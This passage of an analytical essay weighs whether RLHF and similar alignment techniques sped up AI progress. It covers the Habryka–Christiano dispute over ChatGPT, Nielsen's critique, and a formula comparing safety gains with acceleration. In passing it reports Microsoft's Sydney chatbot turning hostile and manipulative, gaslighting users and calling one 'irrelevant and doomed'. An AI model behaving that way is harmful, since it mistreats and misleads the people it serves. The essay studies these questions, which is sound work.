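Another commenter thought the total was inflated. For four large technology companies to invest $50 billion each, each would have to employ about 55,000 people on AI, assuming $2 of capital for every $1 of salary and an average salary of $300,000. The commenter estimated that the four companies' combined investment was closer to $50 billion. If Habryka's figure of $100 billion for startups is right, the total would be about $150 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would increase it by nearly 7%.

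The two more or less agreed on the money but still disagreed about time. Christiano guessed that a lasting 2–5% increase in investment would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, and that a one-year increase would bring it forward by less than a week. For comparison, if progress were proportional to investment, a 2–5% increase for one year would add about 1 to 2.5 weeks of progress. Christiano thought ChatGPT had also sped things up in ways other than investment, and estimated that not releasing it would have delayed powerful AI by 1 to 4 weeks.

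Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He expected much of the new money to go directly towards building general AI, and guessed that this made the money 3 to 5 times as harmful as typical AI investment. He also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, which raises his average estimate. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by 3 to 5 gives 3 to 10 weeks, so this multiplier explains much of the gap between their estimates, and the risk of a race explains most of the rest.

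| | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Added investment | $10 billion | Accepts $10 billion, if the total is $200–500 billion |
| Effect of this money compared with other AI investment | 3 to 5 times as great | No adjustment |
| Effect of ChatGPT on the arrival of powerful AI | 8 to 16 weeks sooner | 1 to 4 weeks sooner |
| Main reason for ChatGPT's success | RLHF | Chat format, easy access and public surprise |

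These are guesses by two people, and neither had data on how investment turns into progress. Habryka later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after seeing the UBS figures on ChatGPT's growth.

The last row of the table matters most for judging RLHF. Habryka claimed that RLHF was responsible for at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which comes to at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano gave no percentage, but if he thought ChatGPT would have kept 90% of its impact without RLHF, then RLHF would account for a tenth of his 1-to-4-week estimate for ChatGPT, or between one and three days. On that assumption, their estimates differ by a factor of more than twenty for RLHF, compared with about five for ChatGPT. Most of the additional disagreement is about how good a product OpenAI could have made without RLHF.

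### Bing's chatbot as a test

Microsoft released a new version of Bing with a chatbot, code-named Sydney, on 7 February 2023. Users found that it could become hostile, manipulative or romantic in long conversations. Habryka argued that Microsoft had trained Sydney with the next best method after RLHF, and that the result was "economically unviable". If so, companies needed RLHF to make a chatbot they could sell.

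His claim about the training came from another commenter, who had guessed that Sydney was an early GPT-4 model tuned only on examples. Some good evidence supported the guess. A Microsoft manager had publicly described the company's safety work in detail, including fine-tuning, simulated conversations and software that classified harmful replies, but had not mentioned reinforcement learning. Microsoft had also had little time to build an RLHF system after ChatGPT's success. And Sydney repeated itself and got stranger as conversations went on, a known weakness of models that learn by imitation. Such a model sees few examples of how to recover from a bad reply, so after writing one it tends to write more like it. RLHF, by contrast, trains a model on its own replies, including bad ones that people mark down.

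Microsoft confirmed part of the guess in March 2023, when it said that Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4. People familiar with the companies' relationship told journalists that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing this version without more training, because reducing inaccurate or bizarre responses would take time. The warning fits the guess, but "more training" need not mean RLHF.

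But there is also evidence that Microsoft used RLHF. A journalist who interviewed the company's managers wrote that it had used RLHF on its version of GPT-4, with hundreds of workers choosing between two answers at a time. His account seems to put this before the Bing chatbot's launch, although the managers may have been describing later versions. Mikhail Parakhin, who helped to run Bing at the time, mentioned "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" when Microsoft updated the chatbot at the start of March. This shows that Microsoft was using RLHF within a month of the launch, but it is unclear whether the version that alarmed people had been trained with it.

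In an April 2026 interview with the technology podcast Latent Space, Parakhin gave a different explanation for Sydney's behaviour. He said that Microsoft had put a lot of effort into shaping Sydney's personality and had deliberately made it "a little bit edgy" because this draws people in. He did not say whether the company had used RLHF. He also said that Microsoft first released Sydney in India, using an older model built with Nvidia, and that users there complained that Sydney was gaslighting them. If similar behaviour appeared with two different models, Microsoft's choices about personality probably contributed to it.

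Fortune (2023) reported that in November 2022, before the launch, a user in India had posted disturbing replies from Sydney on Microsoft's support forum, including one that called the user "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but they resembled those that other people received in February. Parakhin had said that Sydney ran in several markets for a year without any complaints of this kind.

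Even if Microsoft used no RLHF, Sydney and ChatGPT differed in too many other ways for a clean comparison. Sydney had a stronger underlying model and could search the web. Once people began posting its strangest replies, a search about Sydney could add those replies to its prompt. Parakhin also described a fault that made the model mix up who had said what, so that in an argument it would keep arguing. Another commenter thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly, since text-davinci-002 and an early Google chatbot, which had no RLHF, did not repeat themselves this way. A good test would compare careful supervised tuning with RLHF on the same base model, with the same interface and search tool, in thousands of long and hostile conversations.

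Calling Bing's chatbot "unviable" is also too strong. Downloads of Bing rose eightfold after the launch, although Google kept about nine-tenths of the search market. Microsoft kept the chatbot running but limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 a day. These limits dealt with the worst failures. They also made the product less useful, although most conversations lasted only one to three turns. Microsoft's earlier chatbot Tay is a better example of an unviable product. Microsoft shut it down within a day in 2016 after it posted racist and sexist messages on Twitter.

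Habryka's argument does contain a good point about measuring usability, which is that a company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares about its worst replies as well as its average quality. Suppose a model has a million conversations a day and produces something scandalous in one out of 10,000, or 100 a day. If RLHF cuts the rate to one in a million, there is one scandal a day, but a test of average quality would hardly register the improvement. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, did only modestly better than text-davinci-002. Even if Sydney doesn't prove it, RLHF could be worth much more to a company than such comparisons suggest.

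### Competitors and capability research

The timing of Bing's launch is the best evidence that products led to racing. *Microsoft: This is how we integrated ChatGPT-style tech into Bing search* notes that Google rushed out Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, a day before Microsoft released the new Bing. Google had been developing language models for years, so the main change in early 2023 was how urgently it wanted a public product.

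Companies can race to release products without racing to build more competent models. Google could have responded to ChatGPT by tuning a model it already had, designing a chat window and buying computers to serve users, none of which directly makes the best model better. Product competition affects capability research if a company trains a larger model to stay competitive, or if revenue makes the next training run affordable. Both seem likely, but the speed of Google's response doesn't show how much of its spending went into such research. This last link, from product competition to capability research, has the weakest evidence, and Habryka's multiplier of 3 to 5 is a guess about its strength.

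Habryka was at least as worried about the number of competitors as about the investment. He considered Microsoft and Google less careful than the labs then leading the field, and he expected regulation to be much harder to pass once both companies were committed to AI. If he is right, a product can increase risk even if it does not make powerful AI arrive sooner.

### The technique or its release

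Christiano mostly blamed the race on how OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it made available to everyone at its own expense. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant well before this and used it for research without generating any excitement. According to Christiano, Anthropic avoided the excitement deliberately, although it believed that public demonstrations would help it raise money. He concluded that people who worry about racing should object to laboratories creating hype for their own benefit, rather than to safety research that happens to make products more viable. He wasn't sure that OpenAI had set out to create hype, but he thought hype was likely enough that the company can't have worried about it much.

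Anthropic's example shows that a company can develop a technique without starting a race, and that part of ChatGPT's effect came from OpenAI's decision about when to release it. OpenAI gave Microsoft only a few weeks' notice, and some Microsoft executives feared that ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing. A later release could have delayed the public's surprise by months without any change in the research.

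But the technique may still have been partly responsible in this example. If ChatGPT's success required both a well-behaved model and a free public release, neither was the sole cause. The technique also makes a release more tempting. One company's restraint could not keep the method out of products for long, because OpenAI had described it in the InstructGPT paper, and Anthropic itself now sells access to its models. Someone who develops a useful technique at a company that wants customers can expect the company to release it.

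### Nielsen's argument

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about science and technology, makes a broader argument than Habryka's. His *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) calls practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist" because it makes AI systems more attractive to customers, more useful for building other products, more profitable for investors and more acceptable to governments. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, he argues, AI would still get only minor mentions on newspapers' inside pages. He compares alignment techniques to the mechanisms that control when a nuclear bomb explodes, which make bombs worth building because nobody would build one that went off at random.

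Nielsen thinks Christiano only partly faced up to how much his own work had hastened dangerous systems. He also objects to talking about capabilities and safety as separate kinds of work, because he thinks most concrete alignment work is capabilities work. He describes a dilemma in which researchers can only learn to build safe systems by doing practical work, but that work speeds up the arrival of systems that may not be safe. He does not conclude from this that everyone should stop.

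Two years later, *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) restated the argument with RLHF as the main example. RLHF made ChatGPT more polite, which users, governments and the media welcomed, and this helped start a race that investors funded with enormous sums. Nielsen expects the pattern to repeat, with better alignment techniques making each new generation of models acceptable to the public.

The acceleration looks worse to him because he is mainly concerned about the destructive power that very capable AI would give to anyone who controls it, including armies and terrorists. Keeping such a system under control doesn't remove this danger, and other people can adapt the same training methods to build models with fewer restrictions. For someone like Christiano, who mainly fears that AI will escape human control, better alignment techniques reduce the central risk and may justify some acceleration.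 The two could agree on how many weeks sooner powerful AI will arrive because of RLHF and still disagree about whether RLHF was worthwhile.

The comparison with Tay exaggerates the effect of RLHF. Without RLHF, OpenAI would probably have released a model tuned on good examples, as it had with text-davinci-002, rather than another Tay. Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, is a closer example of a badly behaved chatbot, and it got more attention than most products do. Microsoft kept the chatbot running, and companies kept investing. Nielsen is right that products have to behave reasonably well to attract customers, but not as well as ChatGPT did.

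There is also some tension between two of his claims. In the 2025 talk, he advises people not to work on alignment techniques that companies want, because the market will always supply plenty of people to do it. Yet he believes that many people who work on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made a catastrophe more likely. If companies can easily find someone else to do the work, one more researcher adds little to either safety or acceleration. The claims fit together better if they apply to different times. Few people were working on RLHF in 2017, so an individual could make a real difference then, whereas companies now hire large teams to improve how their models behave.

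### Later products

Causes are just as hard to separate in later evidence from coding. Copilot began by suggesting code for a programmer to accept or reject. A coding agent can edit files, run tests and try again, so a customer can hand over a whole task. METR's tests of GPT-4 suggest that post-training matters a great deal for such a product. Few customers would pay for an agent that succeeds one time in 20, as the base model did, but many more might pay for one that succeeds nearly a third of the time, if they can check its work easily.

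Figures for company revenue, users and data-centre spending can't show how much of the growth since 2023 came from elicitation, because each new product has combined a better base model with more post-training, a better scaffold and often a lower price. The totals are consistent both with usability driving investment and with companies investing because the underlying models keep improving. To separate these explanations, a company would have to sell differently tuned versions of the same base model at the same price and compare what customers spend on them.

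One large customer's choices give a better idea of what businesses pay for. Parakhin now works at Shopify, which provides software for online shops, and he told Latent Space that the company constantly tests models and switches whenever a better one appears. To interpret shoppers' searches, Shopify uses a model from Liquid AI with about 300 million weights, because it can respond within 30 milliseconds. Parakhin doesn't consider Liquid AI's models competitive with the leading ones in general ability, but they have taken over a growing share of Shopify's work because they are fast and cheap.

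In this case, usability brought revenue to a company that was not building the most capable models. Such spending may encourage research on speed and efficiency more than on larger training runs. However, for bigger jobs such as sorting products into categories, Shopify starts with the largest model it can find and trains a smaller Liquid model to imitate it on that task, so demand for small, convenient models still creates some demand for large ones. This is one company's account, and Shopify had worked with Liquid AI on the search model.

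### Public and regulatory attention

Popular products also alert the public and governments to AI, which could slow its development. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about a month. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified about AI before a US Senate subcommittee. Regulators would have had little reason to act so quickly over a tool that only software developers used.

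In the argument over ChatGPT, one commenter disputed Habryka's prediction that Microsoft and Google would make regulation harder. Large companies often support rules they can afford to follow and smaller competitors can't. Sudden changes in art and writing might also worry ordinary people enough to support regulation and take the risks of more advanced AI seriously. Habryka and the commenter could both be right, since companies may welcome safety rules that burden their rivals while opposing any that limit their own largest training runs.

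Christiano thought that attracting this attention sooner might be good. In a note he later added to his defence of RLHF, he guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, which included early language model training as well as RLHF, had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He did not think it was a major harm to bring forward by a week a public awakening like the one ChatGPT caused. Little work to reduce the risks of AI was going on in 2018, so losing a week of it did little harm.

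How well a product behaves also affects the kind of attention it attracts. A polite and helpful chatbot shows people that AI is useful, and Nielsen thinks this is how alignment work makes governments more comfortable with AI. Sydney showed people that a large company could release a system whose behaviour it didn't fully control. If regulation depends on public alarm, RLHF may speed up AI partly by preventing the failures that would have caused alarm. But a company can't easily leave its products badly behaved to warn the public, because doing so would harm its customers.

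## How to weigh a technique's benefit against its acceleration

Many techniques make AI both safer and more useful, so anyone deciding whether to work on one has to compare the two effects. In his exchange with Hendrycks, Christiano proposed subtracting one from the other:

$$V = S - XA$$

Here $S$ is safety progress, $A$ is the acceleration of AI, and $X$ is the amount of safety progress that would make up for one unit of acceleration.

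His example compares a pure project, which yields 1 unit of safety and no capabilities, with a mixed project, which yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities. A unit is a discovery that takes a given amount of labour. If one unit of capabilities does as much harm as $X$ units of safety do good, the pure project is worth 1 and the mixed project is worth $10 - X$. The mixed project is better if $X$ is below 9 and does net harm if $X$ is above 10. Christiano preferred the mixed project.

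He was objecting to judging projects by their ratio of safety to capabilities. By that standard, a trivial safety result with no capabilities side effects would beat a major one with a small side effect, because dividing by zero makes the trivial result's ratio infinite. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* defends ratios, mainly as an improvement on sorting techniques into "alignment" and "capabilities". It counts RLHF as both, and criticises RLHF for offering too little alignment for the acceleration it causes.

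The two methods give the same answer about whether to do a single project, since $S - XA$ is positive exactly when $S/A$ is greater than $X$. But they can rank several projects differently. Ranking by the ratio makes sense if acceleration is the main constraint, for example if a laboratory has promised to bring powerful AI no more than a week closer. Usually researchers' time is the tighter constraint, and then ranking by the difference is better.

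Hendrycks described the underlying goal as improving the safety–capabilities ratio, which could also mean the ratio across the whole field. Suppose the field has 100 units of safety and 1,000 of capabilities. The pure project would raise the ratio from 0.100 to 0.101, and the mixed project to about 0.110. On this reading, Hendrycks's goal favours the mixed project too, and his disagreement with Christiano is about how researchers should pursue it.

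### Minimal externalities as a working rule

Hendrycks relied on a distinction from moral philosophy between what makes a choice right and the procedure people should use to choose. Even if the balance of safety and capabilities is what matters, he argued, researchers will misjudge it. They are uncertain about the effects of their work, they face competition and large incentives to build superhuman models, and they want to believe their own projects are good. He therefore wanted them to aim for minimal effects on general capabilities and to measure those effects. He acknowledged that he might be unusually risk-averse and that people would not always meet this standard.

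Bias can make a harmful project look worthwhile. Suppose $X$ is 6 and a project offers 2 units of safety and 1 of acceleration, so it is worth $2 - 6 = -4$. A researcher who doubles the benefit and halves the harm in her estimate gets $4 - 3 = 1$ and goes ahead. Hendrycks's rule would prevent this mistake, but it would also rule out the project with 10 units of safety and 1 of acceleration, which is worth 4.

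In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture gives further reasons to distrust the case for capabilities work. Such work attracts investment, prestige and hype, so people will find arguments for it faster than arguments against it. One group can also accelerate AI without anyone else's agreement, so more acceleration will happen than the safety community as a whole would choose. Conjecture would accept such work only if the case for it were overwhelming.

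In the example, a higher threshold works better than a ban. The researcher's bias makes every project look four times as favourable as it is. If she went ahead only when she estimated the benefit at more than four times the harm from acceleration, she would reject the bad project (4 against 3) and accept the good one (20 against 3). In practice nobody knows how biased they are, which is the best argument for Hendrycks's simpler rule.

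Christiano replied that the question should be settled quantitatively, and that he had seen no reasonable rough calculation that supported so much emphasis on externalities. He thought the rule resembled a moral prohibition, but that most of the good reasons for prohibitions didn't apply to it, and that following it would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety for small delays. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* similarly argues that holding back alignment research for fear of speeding up AI is rarely justified by an unbiased comparison of harms and benefits.

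He was more sympathetic to a narrower rule against building bigger models sooner to study their safety problems. Acceleration is larger when someone is aiming for it, and research that needs better models can wait until they exist. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* raises a different doubt about deliberately speeding up the abilities an AI would need to do alignment research. People would also have to trust the AI with that research, and the post says trust will probably be harder to achieve than skill.

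Christiano has also agreed with part of Hendrycks's diagnosis. In another discussion, he said that people probably underestimate the risks of their own work, both because they are attached to it and because the least worried people are the ones who do it. He proposed outside oversight. Where it is available, this seems better than a strict rule, because a reviewer with no stake in a project can still approve a good one.

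### Replaceability

A technique accelerates AI less if other people would soon have developed it anyway. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano wrote that RLHF was becoming more important to companies, which also made it more certain that somebody would develop it. Asked for evidence, he pointed to John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI, he believed, had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3's success. Christiano thought Schulman would have developed RLHF or something equally good without any earlier safety work. He also thought that if the world had never adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well.

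Habryka was unconvinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might not have worked on RLHF if someone had convinced him that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this and said that Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka's objection is still important, because if every safety researcher expects another to do the work, none of them seems to make a difference individually, though together they may matter a great deal. The right comparison is with people who would have done the work for reasons other than safety.

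Conjecture objects that markets for ideas become efficient only when many well-informed people compete in them. Few researchers worked at the frontier of machine learning, and they faced little commercial pressure before ChatGPT, so years may pass before anyone else uses an idea that seems obvious to one person. Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, which took a few years to spread beyond a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. Christiano argues in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that it spread slowly because few people had access to GPT-3 and the method did not yet work very well.

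Both sides can accept that someone would have invented RLHF eventually. What matters is how much later. Suppose a technique makes the whole field progress 5% faster, and that others would have found it after six months. For those six months the field moves 5% faster than it would have, and afterwards it moves at the same pace either way. Powerful AI arrives sooner by

$$0.05 \times 182 \approx 9 \text{ days}$$

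If others would have needed two years, the figure is about 37 days. Someone else would have found the technique eventually, so it would be wrong to count its whole effect on progress, but also wrong to count none of it. Christiano made the same point about the investment that followed ChatGPT.

A small early gain in capabilities brings a dangerous system much closer only if it also raises the growth rate, for example by attracting investment. Suppose capabilities double every year and a technique adds a one-off 5%. Each later level of capability then arrives $\log_2 1.05$ years earlier, which is about 0.07 years, or 26 days. Conjecture argues that even a small early gain has large consequences, because progress is exponential for a while. This is only partly right, because the gap in capabilities keeps growing but the gap in time stays at 26 days. If someone else would have added the same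 5% six months later, both gaps close completely at that point.

Replaceability also reduces the benefit. If a technique adds $s$ to safety and $r$ to acceleration for each month that it arrives early, and it arrives $L$ months early, its value is

$$V = L(s - Xr)$$

A smaller $L$ makes the technique matter less, but it cannot turn a harmful technique into a good one. Habryka complained that people who defended RLHF by saying others would have done it anyway had also claimed that it probably would not have happened without them. These claims are consistent only if the safety benefit came from something that others would have left out. When a commenter said that replaceable work must be neutral, Christiano answered that doing things sooner and differently matters.

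He also acknowledged that the early start may have gained little. The objection he found most convincing was that most of the research meant to follow RLHF did not work well with GPT-3 and seems to have started working later, so researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods suited to smaller models. He had expected more advanced methods, such as having AI systems debate each other, to give interesting results with models about a hundred times smaller than those they turned out to need.

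*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, written after the Hugging Face incident in 2026, applies this reasoning to AI companies. A company funds safety research until another dollar spent on it earns no more than a dollar spent on capabilities. Someone who joins to do work the company wants anyway, such as training models not to take harmful actions, then changes the total very little. According to the post, policy advocacy and more ambitious safety research would probably have more effect, since companies have less reason to pay for them. Real budgets don't follow this rule exactly, but the argument is still a good reason to doubt large claims about the benefits or harms of commercially useful safety work.

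### Christiano's estimates of the acceleration

Christiano estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about capability externalities, they would speed up AI progress by less than 1%. He reasoned that even 10% more people working directly on capabilities would speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress depends heavily on computing power. Safety researchers would add less because they aren't trying to speed anything up. He called this a rough argument from general principles and said people should look at the facts of each case.

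The same assumptions give a rough value for $X$. Imagine 10,000 researchers, 1,000 of whom work on safety. If another 1,000 capabilities researchers would speed up progress by 3%, each of them adds 0.003%. A year of one person's capabilities work therefore brings powerful AI 0.00003 years closer and costs the safety researchers

$$1{,}000 \times 0.00003 = 0.03$$

researcher-years. With labour as the unit, $X$ is about 0.03, or 300 times smaller than the value at which Christiano's preference would flip. This leaves out what governments could do with the extra time, and $X$ would be higher if work done close to the danger is worth more. But those corrections would have to be enormous to reach 9.

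The weak point is the assumption that safety researchers' discoveries have typical effects. If RLHF advanced AI as much as hundreds of ordinary researcher-years of capabilities work, the mixed project describes it poorly. A commenter argued that people worried about safety produce some of the field's most valuable ideas, that RLHF is the prime example, and that research on the inner workings of models might produce the next one. Christiano answered that most such ideas make no difference to progress, because the field already overrates clever ideas and underrates spending money on larger models. He thought that to the extent people concerned about safety had accelerated AI, they had done so almost entirely by correcting that mistake sooner, especially through OpenAI's training of GPT-3.

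That was a deliberate capabilities advance, not a side effect of safety research, so it doesn't count against his estimate of less than 1%. It still matters to anyone deciding whether to encourage safety-minded people to join AI companies. The estimate also conflicts with Habryka's view of ChatGPT. Over five years, 1% is 18 days for the whole safety field, while Habryka attributed at least four weeks to RLHF alone.

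Christiano guessed that his own work brought powerful AI a few days closer, based on his impression of how he compared with other contributors rather than on any measurement. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, his wild guess was that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI from 2017 to 2020, but not among the top 10, and that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent. Over four years, 0.3% is a little over four days, which is consistent with his guess of a few days.

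Christiano's view that the acceleration did little harm also depends on which days it removed. If safety work grows in response to AI progress, reaching each stage a few days sooner removes a few days from 2018, when few people did such work. If safety work mostly needs calendar time, for training researchers or passing laws, the lost days come at the end, when they are most valuable. Christiano emphasises the response to progress, and the surge of interest after ChatGPT supports him, but laws and institutions also take years to create.

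### The negative alignment tax

Lightman and colleagues wrote that step-by-step feedback has a negative alignment tax because the method, which they considered safer, also performed better. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues that researchers should look for more methods like this. Companies will keep building more capable AI whatever safety researchers prefer, and even those that care little about safety will adopt a method that improves performance. The ideal technique would eliminate the risk of extinction and be one that nobody could compete without.

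Adoption can matter a lot in Christiano's formula. Suppose a costly method would add 10 units of safety if everyone used it, but only 5% of developers do, so it adds 0.5. Everyone might adopt a method that adds 3 units of safety and improves products. If that method also adds 1 unit of acceleration, it is worth $3 - X$, which makes it the better choice whenever $X$ is below 2.5.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* gives RLHF as its main example, since RLHF makes models less toxic and every leading laboratory uses some form of it. It also cites a 2022 Anthropic finding that alignment training made large models more capable but made models with fewer than about 10 billion weights worse. It claims that GPT-4 is far more useful than its base model, which is true of usability, but the two models' exam averages are nearly equal, so there is little evidence of a gain in raw competence. Its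 evidence from OpenAI's o1 models is weaker still, because it assumes that OpenAI rewarded each step of their reasoning. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied this in its public documents.

The argument has support among safety researchers. In a survey of more than 100 researchers with grants for alignment work, about 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities. They expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capabilities than they were. However, a strict rule would restrict these researchers' own projects, so their agreement is weak evidence that such projects are safe.

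Critics made several objections in the comments:

- RLHF combines training for helpfulness with training for harmlessness. If raters rewarded only helpfulness, the model would probably be more useful still, so harmlessness may have a cost that the combined result hides.
- A method can improve performance and still have a positive tax, if the company could have bought a larger improvement with the same money.
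- The average effect of alignment work on usefulness is different from the extra difficulty of building a safe transformative AI instead of a dangerous one. The first can be a gain while the second remains a heavy cost.
- RLHF teaches models to avoid behaviour that people recognise as bad. This may hide deeper failures while making AI more profitable.

The third objection is the most damaging, because the argument needs to show that far more capable systems will be safe, and RLHF's commercial success is little evidence of that. Adoption is still a benefit when a method addresses a serious failure. But companies are likely to develop a method themselves if they want it, so a researcher adds most by finding one whose advantages they have not yet noticed.

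### Three techniques compared

A technique's value depends on its circumstances as well as on how it works. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* compares research to a technology tree, where a result helps or harms depending on what it unlocks next. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* adds that researchers have to consider who will receive their ideas and how those people will use them.

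The table applies the formula to three techniques, using invented numbers. With an assumed 1,000 safety researchers, each day of acceleration removes 1,000 researcher-days of safety work.

| Technique | Increase in the pace of AI | How much sooner it arrives | Acceleration | Safety gain needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better reward model | 0.5% | 3 months | 0.46 days | 460 researcher-days |
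| Prompting method that others would publish in a month | 1% | 1 month | 0.3 days | 300 researcher-days |
| Prompting method that others would publish in two years | 1% | 2 years | 7.3 days | 7,300 researcher-days |
| Private elicitation with a 5% chance of leaking | 1% if it leaks | 3 months | 0.05 days on average | 46 researcher-days |

If the reward model can spot confident false answers that human raters tend to like, the safety gain could be large, because Christiano's list of promising research includes training AI to answer correctly where people can't easily judge the result. A reward model that only predicts customers' tastes more accurately would do much less for safety. Using the scores to choose between responses doesn't change the main model's raw competence, but training on them might raise it. Both uses make the model considerably more usable, because its first answer becomes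 more reliable.

The project is highly replaceable, because companies lose customers over false answers and already pay people to reduce them. The break-even figure of 460 researcher-days is about two people's work for a year, which looks easy to reach. But if a company would have built the same reward model three months later, the safety gain also lasts only three months. The project is most valuable if it targets a failure that customers don't notice.

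The safety gain from publishing a prompting method is mostly that governments and outside researchers learn what existing models can do. The method may also make reasoning easier to monitor, or let a smaller model do a larger one's work. Raw competence does not change at first if the budget already allowed for a good prompt, but it can rise in later models. Conjecture notes that laboratories began training models to reason step by step once the method of prompting them to do so became public. Usability improves immediately for everyone who reads about the method.

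People can discover a prompting technique long before it becomes widely known, as they did with chain-of-thought prompting. For a researcher deciding whether to publish, the relevant delay is therefore the time until someone else would have publicised the method, rather than discovered it. With the numbers in the table, increasing that delay from a month to two years multiplies the required safety gain by 24. Publishing a simple trick accelerates capabilities very little if developers already use it, but needs a much stronger case if they have overlooked it.

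The safety benefit of privately eliciting a model's abilities in a danger test is a more accurate estimate of what the model can do. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, points out that companies' commitments to act when a model crosses a danger threshold depend on accurate evaluations. Sixteen AI companies signed such commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The test does not make the released model more capable or easier for customers to use.

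The chance that someone else would have found the same abilities anyway varies. Large developers run their own tests, but they have a commercial reason to stop looking before they find something that would delay a release, so outside evaluators may find abilities that nobody else would have reported in time. These findings help only if someone acts on them. Christiano favors publishing much of what evaluators learn, and he thinks a realistic improvement in people's understanding of AI capabilities could cut the risk by tens of percent. Someone who accepted his other guesses would have to weigh acceleration 5 to 10 times as heavily as he does to oppose sharing the results.

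The acceleration stays small only if the evaluators' prompts and scaffolds stay out of the product, which is hard to ensure inside a company that also sells the model. A developer could have a separate team do the elicitation and pass on only the results.
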